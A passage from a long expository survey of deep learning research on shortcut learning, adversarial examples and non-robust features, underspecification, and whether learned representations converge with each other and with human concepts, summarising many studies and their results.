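| Background matches in 100% | 61.6% | 6.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 24.8% | 4.5% |

Even the network trained without a single exception could recognise the birds almost as well as one trained only on birds. It still made many mistakes on ordinary pictures because the background outweighed the bird. The bird features may have come partly from ImageNet, which the network had already learned to classify.

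The researchers therefore also trained networks from random weights on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the shortcut. The bottom half showed the intended feature, which was a 7 or 9 in one version, a coat or dress in another, and a car or truck in a third. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every picture in at least one of the groups with mismatched halves.

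To find out whether the networks had still learned something about the bottom half, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the output of the last convolutional layer, using examples in which the top half was no longer informative. When the shortcut had worked in every training picture, this classifier did well with digits and clothing but not with cars and trucks. When the shortcut had failed in even 1% of the training pictures, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, for all three versions. Networks can therefore fail to learn the intended feature, but in these tests this happened only when the shortcut was perfect and also much simpler than that feature.

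This result suggests a repair that Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting. They train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group. The other layers stay the same, so the repair takes little extra computation.

| Task | Worst-group error before | Worst-group error after | Average error before | Average error after |
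|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.1% | 7.1% | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| CelebA | 53.1% | 11.7% | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| MultiNLI | 34.1% | 25.3% | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| CivilComments | 44.4% | 29.9% | 7.9% | 12.8% |

Changing only the weights on existing features greatly reduces worst-group error on Waterbirds and CelebA. Average error rises because the shortcut helps on the usual mix of pictures. Worst-group error remains high on the two language tasks. On MultiNLI, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the worst group's loss reached a worst-group error of 22.3%, so the features from ordinary training may be part of the problem there.

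Retraining only the last layer is less effective at correcting a preference for texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on pictures with random painting styles. In the conflict test, the share of its choices that matched shape rose from 21% to 34%, far short of the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training the whole network. Much of the preference for texture must therefore come from earlier layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group, but the retrained models were still susceptible to shortcuts.

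### Where shortcuts sit in the layers

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to its reliance on shortcuts. They divided each of four kinds of image network into six blocks, with the final layer as the sixth. Some blocks learned from clean data, in which the shortcut was uninformative, and the others learned from skewed data, in which it nearly always matched the label. All the blocks trained at the same time, so they could adapt to each other.

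A pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on clean Waterbirds pictures had an error of 2.1% on clean test pictures. When it learned from pictures with matching backgrounds in 127 of every 128 cases, its error rose to 18.2%. Two mixed networks show where the extra error came from:

| Earlier blocks learned from | Final layer learned from | Error on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | Clean pictures | 2.1% |
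| Skewed pictures | Clean pictures | about 7.5% |
| Clean pictures | Skewed pictures | about 2.2% |
| Skewed pictures | Skewed pictures | 18.2% |

Using clean data for the final layer alone removed about two thirds of the extra error. This is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining, but the remaining third shows that the shortcut had also damaged the earlier features. Across the three datasets and four architectures, the share removed ranged from 67% to 88%.

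In the third row, a final layer trained on skewed pictures did almost no harm when the features below it came from clean pictures. The network did badly only when both the features and the final layer were trained on skewed pictures. So it is misleading to say that the problem lies only in the final layer, even if retraining that layer is often the easiest repair.

Shortcut features form at different depths. In one of Tsoy and Konstantinov's tests, the shortcut was a small digit blended into the corner of a picture, and most networks picked it up in early or middle blocks. For gender in CelebA, about 60% of the effect came from the block just before the final layer. No single block accounted for a whole shortcut, and Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt that one layer-by-layer repair would work for every dataset and architecture.

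### What each remedy requires designers to know

The simplest remedy is subsampling, which means randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. In the artificial dataset, this would leave 600 examples, 300 of them exceptions to the shortcut. A model that relies on the shortcut still has to memorise 300 examples, but one that relies on the intended feature now has to memorise only about 95.

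On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subsample of 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with reweighting had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of size in all of Sagawa and colleagues' tests, so that larger models did better on the worst group.

Under the compression formula, discarding majority examples could favour the shortcut, but only if the intended feature takes many more bits to describe. In Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data, both features are equally simple, so discarding examples can only help the intended one. The CelebA result fits the memorisation argument better, but discarding examples might still hurt a more complex intended feature.

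The remedies differ in the information they need:

| Method | What the designer has to know | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | The group of every training example | Discards most of the data |
| Group reweighting | The group of every training example | Stops working if a large network fits every example |
| Last-layer retraining | The groups in a smaller, separate set that includes all of them | Can't add a feature the network hasn't learned |
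| Class balancing | Only the labels | Can make a rare group rarer |

Balancing classes by discarding data can raise worst-group error, as LaBonte and colleagues found on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds in that dataset by 3.3 to 1, so discarding landbirds at random until the classes are equal reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. On CelebA, the same method lowered worst-group error. There it discards only non-blond people, so it keeps every blond man.

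Some methods guess the groups. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one network, treats the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to a shortcut, and gives them more weight when training a second network. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, Just Train Twice had a worst-group error of 13.3% on Waterbirds and 18.9% on CelebA. But choosing its settings still required examples with known groups, as it does for almost all methods of this kind.

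If a shortcut holds for every training example, the first two methods cannot work, because there are no exceptions to keep or reweight. Last-layer retraining can still work, but only if designers know what the shortcut is and collect new examples that break it. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a pneumonia-detection network that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Group labels could not have helped until someone had noticed the tokens.

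## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People could see the metal tokens in the chest X-rays, but other patterns that predict the label are too faint to notice. The main evidence that networks use such patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

### How a tiny change alters the answer

To make an adversarial example, an attacker keeps the network's parameters fixed and applies gradient descent to the picture. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's scores, moves all the pixels a short step in the direction that favours a chosen wrong class, and repeats. A limit keeps every pixel close to its original value, commonly within 4 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People still see the same object, perhaps with some faint noise.

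Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified 94.1% of normal test pictures, but only 3.7% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 3 units, and 0.7% when the limit was 8 units.

Small changes can have a large effect because a picture contains so many numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose these are on a scale from 0 to 1, and one class has a faint fixed pattern that shifts each number up or down by 0.01, while the other class has the opposite pattern. If the numbers also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, nobody could see the pattern. But a network can multiply each number by +1 or −1 to match the pattern and take the average. The result is centred on +0.01 or −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.0018, so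 its sign gives the wrong class less than once in ten million pictures.

An attacker can reverse this prediction by shifting every number by 0.02 (about 5 units out of 255) against the pattern. The same attack would only reduce a visible brightness difference from 0.3 to 0.28.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give formal definitions for two classes with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

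average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the worst change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

average of [the lowest value of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but averages below zero in the second, so the attacker can reverse its link to the label. In the example above, the faint pattern scores about 0.98 before the attack and −0.98 after it.

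Ordinary training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since either can lower the loss. Adversarial training replaces the training pictures at each step with adversarial versions but keeps the correct labels. A non-robust feature in these pictures points to the wrong label, so relying on it raises the loss.

### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether adversarial changes contain information about the real classes. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they picked a new class, changed the pixels slightly until the network assigned the picture to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these altered pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

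In one version of the experiment, they gave each picture a random new class. In the other, the new class depended on the old one, so all dogs might become cats and all cats birds. They also repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, nine-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
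| Altered pictures, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the random version, dogs are about equally likely to get any label, so a picture's visible content barely predicts its label. The new network has to learn from the tiny changes. If these were just quirks of the first network, learning them wouldn't help with normal pictures, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be about 10%. The new network got 63.3% on unaltered test pictures, which suggests that normal pictures already contain patterns like the ones the attack added.

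The attack might have added faint traces of visible features, such as a slight outline of a cat. The fixed version addresses this concern because every picture labelled "cat" in it shows a dog, so a network that relied on visible features would call normal dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The network could have fitted its training labels with visible features alone, but it learned enough from the tiny changes to classify 43.7% of normal pictures correctly.

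Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues tried the random version on five sets of medical images, and the new networks beat chance on all five. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 59.24% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where chance is 50%.

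The result also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on altered pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures, as one would expect if different architectures tend to learn the same non-robust features.

These experiments show that tiny changes can carry information about real classes. They don't identify the patterns in normal pictures that the changes imitate, and most of the later disagreement is about what those patterns are.

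### Training on robust features only

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They made a robust network by adversarial training. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's features for it, measured just before the final layer, nearly matched those for the training picture. They then gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Anything left over from the unrelated picture had no link to that label, so in principle only features used by the robust network could still help predict it.

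They then trained a new network on these pictures without adversarial training, and it became much more robust. As a control, they built a second set of pictures by matching the features of an ordinary network, and training on that set gave almost no robustness. The figures below come from the replication by Crawford and colleagues.

| Training | Normal pictures | Changes of up to 3 units | Changes of up to 8 units |
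|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to a robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on pictures matched to an ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing the data alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the vulnerability depends partly on the data. But the new network failed almost completely under the stronger attack, while the adversarially trained network got 61.6% right.

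Crawford and colleagues argue that the matched pictures still contain non-robust features. When they used the new network to build another set of matched pictures, the results looked like those from an ordinary network. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, and ordinary training on the matched pictures can use those parts.

### Patterns in the data or flaws in one network

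Some adversarial examples don't seem to use predictive patterns at all. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 2019 demonstration by Nakkiran. Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs and have developed a way to measure how common they are.

The researchers trained four more networks with the same architecture as the attacked one but different random starting weights. An adversarial change that alters a real pattern in the data should affect these networks too, while one that exploits a flaw found only in the attacked network should barely affect them. They measured how far the change moved the four networks' average output, as a fraction of the typical difference between normal pictures of the two classes. The last column of the table shows how often this fraction was below a tenth.

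| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy of the attacked network | Successful attacks that hardly affected the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 units | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 units | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 units | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Very small attacks therefore mostly exploit flaws in one network, and larger ones mostly alter patterns that all the networks use.

Crawford and colleagues also made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not the others. Training on these examples gave close to chance accuracy on normal pictures, at 11.3% when they were relabelled with random new classes and 7.8% with fixed ones. Small crops, flips, rotations and colour changes returned about 86% of these examples to their correct class, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong class about 95% of the time.

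The two weaknesses also respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find flat solutions, reduced the share of bugs among the smallest attacks from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at about 3 units, whereas adversarial training raised it to about 13.

This is the best evidence that Ilyas and colleagues were right about many adversarial examples but not all. The measure assumes, though, that networks with different starting weights learn the same features. If only one of the five networks had learned some real but rare pattern, an attack on that pattern would count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues also think that the two types lie on a continuum.

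### Do the patterns help other training methods?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of training. They made robust and non-robust versions of two image sets by the matching method, using networks trained on labels. They then trained new models on these pictures without labels, using three methods. Contrastive learning gives similar internal features to altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion models remove noise. They trained a linear classifier on each model's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original pictures.

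On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust version gave 65% of the original accuracy with ordinary supervised training but only 14% with a diffusion model. The robust version gave 88% and 86% respectively. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust version gave 31% with the worst-performing method, compared with 79% for the robust version. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods.

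Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern planted in the training pictures to trigger a particular label. The comparison goes too far, because the networks in the relabelling experiment did well on unaltered pictures, which contain no planted pattern.

The results show that these features are much less general than those people can see. A method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting those labels. Such a pattern is a poor basis for other tasks, but it can still predict the label.

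### Small parts of visible features

Another possibility is that non-robust features are fragments of things people do see. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest that a network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose or to a cat's whiskers. Such a detail could be easy to alter and look meaningless on its own, yet always appear with a feature people can see.

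To test this, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial pictures, in which only non-robust features were useful. They then tested these networks on pictures matched to a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than guessing.

With random new classes, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures was between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. With fixed new classes, which rule out help from traces of visible features, it was between 11% and 14%. On the nine-class ImageNet pictures, accuracy was between 24% and 31% with random classes and between 22% and 24% with fixed ones, compared with 11% for guessing.

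The ImageNet result is fairly convincing, but the CIFAR-10 result with fixed classes is only just above chance. Crawford and colleagues' finding makes both harder to interpret, because pictures matched to a robust network may still contain non-robust features. But if the two kinds of feature are this hard to separate, that suggests they overlap. Some non-robust features are probably parts of visible ones, though we can't tell from these experiments how many.

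In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples come from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap slightly. If a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, an attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 raises that feature by 0.5. On this view, the relabelling experiment works because the adversarial changes activate combinations of useful features that interfere with each other.

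In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally made a model more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and couldn't control it, so they could test only whether robust training seemed to reduce it. It did, which is consistent with their account but doesn't show that superposition causes adversarial examples in real networks.

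### Whether people respond to the same changes

An alteration that makes a network mistake an elephant for a clock might also affect people slightly, even though they still see an elephant. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture. For example, both might show an omelette, with one altered to make networks see a cat and the other a truck. People had unlimited time to choose which looked more like a cat.

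When each pixel could change by at most 2 units, people chose the version favoured by the networks 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the changes chose that version 85.3% of the time. The effect on the 389 participants was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes.

The researchers also asked other questions about the same pairs, such as which version looked more like a truck. People's answers changed with the question, so they weren't just picking the clearer or more distorted picture. When people classified a single altered picture, they made few mistakes, even with changes of up to 16 units.

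Part of the effect may come from faint but visible structure. Some of the networks produced changes that followed the edges of objects, and people tended to prefer pictures where these edges were stronger. This fits the idea that some non-robust features are parts of visible ones.

Earlier studies used more obvious alterations and reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often guess which label a machine would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak, depended on the choice of images and possible answers, and fell to near chance when they controlled for such factors. The later experiment used subtler changes than either study, so it is better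 evidence that people and machines share a sensitivity, but it also shows that this sensitivity is much weaker in people.

### Error or discovery?

Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to a picture shouldn't matter. If a network is trained only to predict labels, its training objective doesn't favour a cat's ears over an invisible pattern that predicts "cat" equally well.

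In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether a pattern that predicts reliably but means nothing to people is a mistake or a discovery. He starts from a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up word for things that are green before some future date or blue after it. Both descriptions fit the observations, so why expect emeralds to be green after that date? W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive.

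Quine's answer gives people some reason to trust the properties they notice, but that isn't a reason to distrust properties they can't notice. Human ancestors never had to predict how a protein folds, for example. AlphaFold, a deep learning system, beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 proteins the first time it entered a leading competition. Buckner speculates that such systems succeed by using patterns that are spread across the whole molecule and that people can't grasp, much like non-robust features in pictures.

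A pattern can be predictive without being a property of the thing under study. Buckner calls such a pattern an artifact, as distinct from signal and noise. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where a bright light is, but it is an effect of the camera, not an object in the scene. It misleads only people who don't know what causes it. Non-robust features could likewise be artifacts of how a network processes images.

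A pattern that people cannot see can still be real rather than an artifact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people. A biologist might need those contrasts to explain how a bird chooses a mate.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell the difference: finding out which design choices produce each type of pattern, checking whether very different methods find the same one, and testing whether changing the pattern changes the thing it predicts.

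The evidence so far is mixed on the second test. Networks with different architectures and random starting weights learn many of the same non-robust features, so these features aren't accidents of one network. But networks trained without labels use them much less. The shared features could also be artifacts of the photographs, since all the networks learn from the same pictures.

The third test suits proteins better than photographs. If scientists could alter a hidden pattern in a protein and predict how its fold would change, they would have good reason to think the pattern was real. But editing a photograph never changes the animal that was photographed, whether the edit removes an ear or a texture people cannot see.

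Someone choosing a classifier has more practical need to know whether the pattern will still predict the label where the classifier is used. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. They tested both on normal medical images and then on images with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

| Images | Training | Normal images | Corrupted images |
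|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Discouraging non-robust features lowered scores by 10 to 12 points on normal images but raised them by 21 to 33 points on corrupted ones. Adversarial training gave the best results on corrupted images for all of the five image sets except the pneumonia X-rays. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead ordinary networks on some unaltered photographs that robust networks classify better.

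A hospital whose images closely match the training data might therefore want to keep these features, while one with different equipment might do better without them. Mouton and colleagues used artificial corruptions and images of only 32 × 32 pixels. They also didn't train the ordinary networks on corrupted images, and doing so might have narrowed the gap. It is still unknown how much doing without these features would help with a real change of scanner.

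## How far learned representations match human concepts

Two networks with the same test accuracy can rely on different features, even if they share an architecture, a dataset and a training method. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on new examples from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

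One of their simplest examples is an epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate only this difference from early data. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give growth of 0.2 a day. But the model predicts a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair, and about 5% for the second.

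### Fifty networks that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose differences that don't show up on the ordinary test set. Some inputs were heavily corrupted ImageNet pictures, and others came from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

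| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7 points) | 51.5% (0.8 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a weak predictor of how well it handled corrupted ones. Two copies typically gave different answers on 16% of ordinary pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures.

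The variation among the 50 copies suggests that the training data left some choices to chance. If a shortcut had predicted the labels better than the intended feature, all the copies should have learned it and failed in the same way. But chance explains only a small part of the failure. Pixelation cut average accuracy by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another, so most of the weakness was shared.

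In a study by D'Amour and colleagues, how strongly language models relied on gender also depended partly on their random seeds. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models matched human scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. Across the models, the correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

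### Two networks that draw the same skull

Stress tests can distinguish two networks only if their outputs differ on some input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks whose outputs were almost identical on every input to see whether their representations (the values of their hidden neurons) were also alike.

The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce badly organised representations. A representation is fractured if it handles one regularity with separate mechanisms, such as one for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. It is entangled if properties that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing a person's hair colour in a generated image also changes the trees behind them. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has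 one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent properties apart.

Kumar and colleagues took their examples from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network produced each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Users saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the chosen networks to make the next 15. Researchers call this an open-ended search because it had no fixed target.

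One line of images led to a skull. The researchers rewrote the network that produces it as a standard layered network, without changing what it computed. They then started the same architecture from random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels, which gave an image that looks the same as the original.

Because each input is a position, any hidden neuron's output can also be drawn as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. This network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has many more, most of them irregular, and the two sides of the skull match only in the final layer.

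The researchers also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, this often changed the skull in a way people could describe, such as opening its mouth or closing one eye. In the trained network, it distorted the image. Results were similar for images of a butterfly and an apple, and for networks with ordinary ReLU neurons. The trained network looked only slightly more orderly when the researchers examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones.

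Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Picbreeder users found a symmetric pattern long before they found a skull, so later images inherited the symmetry, whereas gradient descent fitted the network to the finished image from the start. They also cite a 2011 study in which the evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image and produced networks much more bloated than the originals, so the cause may be the fixed target rather than gradient descent.

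### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models could have the same problem, but the networks they studied are tiny. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, a later study of the same kind of images, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) pruned a network that started with 5,477 weights. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 1.5 million times as large. A network with 5,477 weights also isn't over-parameterised for this task, since a 256 × 256 pixel image contains 196,608 colour values.

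The comparison also favours the evolved networks. People had picked them out from a vast number of others that produced only shapeless blobs, and each target image came from a network that was already well organised. Gradient descent had to copy a single image, while a language model learns from many examples of the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might cause a network to unify its representation.

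Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is behavioural. GPT-3 added three pencils, two pens and four erasers correctly in all three attempts, but gave a total of ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. GPT-4 got both right. They say this could mean that the newer model has a single mechanism for adding, or separate mechanisms that all work. This makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone, because failures support it but it is also compatible with success. The skull shows that correct outputs don't guarantee an orderly representation, but whether large models have disorderly ones is still unknown.

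### Whether gradient descent can do better

Do and colleagues found that gradient descent can produce more orderly features in the right architecture. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained most of its weights, some of the hidden patterns became symmetric. They also trained fully connected networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose patterns closely matched another neuron's. This reduced the 5,477-weight network to 343 weights and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. The number of layers that worked best differed from image to image.

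Researchers scored each network by changing its weights one at a time and using a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the fraction of weights that passed this check. Three standard pruning methods scored zero, while the researchers' own method scored above zero on all three images. The score is a crude measure of organisation, though, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

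Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They added a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden patterns, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. Regular patterns are easier to compress, and the method made the hidden patterns of a trained butterfly network visibly more regular. It also helped a small transformer learn division modulo 97, and when combined with weight decay, it let the transformer reach 99% accuracy on held-out problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. Open-ended search therefore isn't the only way to get more regular representations, although division modulo 97 is a very regular task.

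Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of the researchers behind the original hypothesis, tested whether better organisation has practical benefits. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, they studied how further training damages what a network has already learned. They built a small network by hand to compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so that later weights could change the slope on both sides at once. They trained it on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and measured its error on negative inputs. The error grew only slightly, while ordinary trained networks deteriorated much faster.

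The advantage disappeared when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't share the symmetry, and it was reliable only when the slope changed in at least five small steps. Evolved Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones, but most of the new images came from changing a single weight in the evolved network, which gave it a head start. The evolved networks still forgot less on two new targets made with image-editing software, though not every such target worked equally well.

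Lehman and Stanley also added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with outgoing weights near zero so that the images stayed the same at first. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot. They suggest that further training turned the spare neurons into new features that didn't fit the existing organisation. Extra width can help a network find a feature, but here it made an orderly solution harder to preserve.

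### Do large models converge?

Evidence from larger models is more encouraging. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. In their tests, more capable models had more similar representations, even when one model processed images and the other text.

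To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, such as 1,000 pictures. For each network, they make a table showing how similar its representations of each pair of pictures are, then check whether the two tables agree. The networks can have different widths because researchers compare only the tables.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common scores rise with network size even without a real increase in similarity. A standard score called centred kernel alignment shows why. If two networks each have d completely random features, their score on n pictures is roughly

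d / (d + n)

With 1,000 pictures, two unrelated networks would have a similarity score of about 0.09 at a width of 100 and about 0.91 at a width of 10,000. Very wide random features place all the pictures at nearly the same distance from each other, so the networks' tables comparing the pictures look alike even though the networks are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the score expected by chance, which they did by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer matched between the two networks. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in the other, even when one model processed images and the other text. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that this agreement on neighbours still increases with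 model size, but agreement on the distances between them does not. For example, two models might both place a husky next to a wolf, but at different distances.

This weaker form of convergence is compatible with the variation that D'Amour and colleagues found, because networks can group ordinary pictures in similar ways and still respond differently to pixelated ones.

Models can agree with each other without matching human concepts. Models trained on similar data with similar objectives can learn the same shortcuts, and even different architectures learn some of the same non-robust features, which people can't see. Agreement between image and text models is harder to explain this way, because a faint pattern of pixels has no counterpart in text. But cows appear in fields in both photos and text, so both kinds of model could associate cows with grass.

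### How researchers compare models with people

A direct comparison needs human judgements, which researchers often collect by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the largest collection used in these studies, THINGS, as 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people on 1,854 pictures of objects. To get an answer from a vision model, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as the model's choice. The model's score is the share of human answers it matches, and guessing would match a third.

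People don't always agree, so a perfect score is impossible. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) measures human consensus as the probability that two randomly chosen people give the same answer. If 60% of people choose the first picture, 30% the second and 10% the third, consensus is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. But a model that chooses the first picture will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model can therefore score above human consensus just by giving the most popular answer, even if its representation is no closer to human concepts than a person's.

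How well a model matches human judgements of similarity also depends on which aspect people are comparing. A red mug is like a red ball in colour and like a white mug in use. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* therefore scores models separately for each named aspect. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites classic evidence that human judgements change with context and can be asymmetric: people may judge A to be more like B than B is like A. A fixed distance between two representations can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

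### Are more accurate models closer to people?

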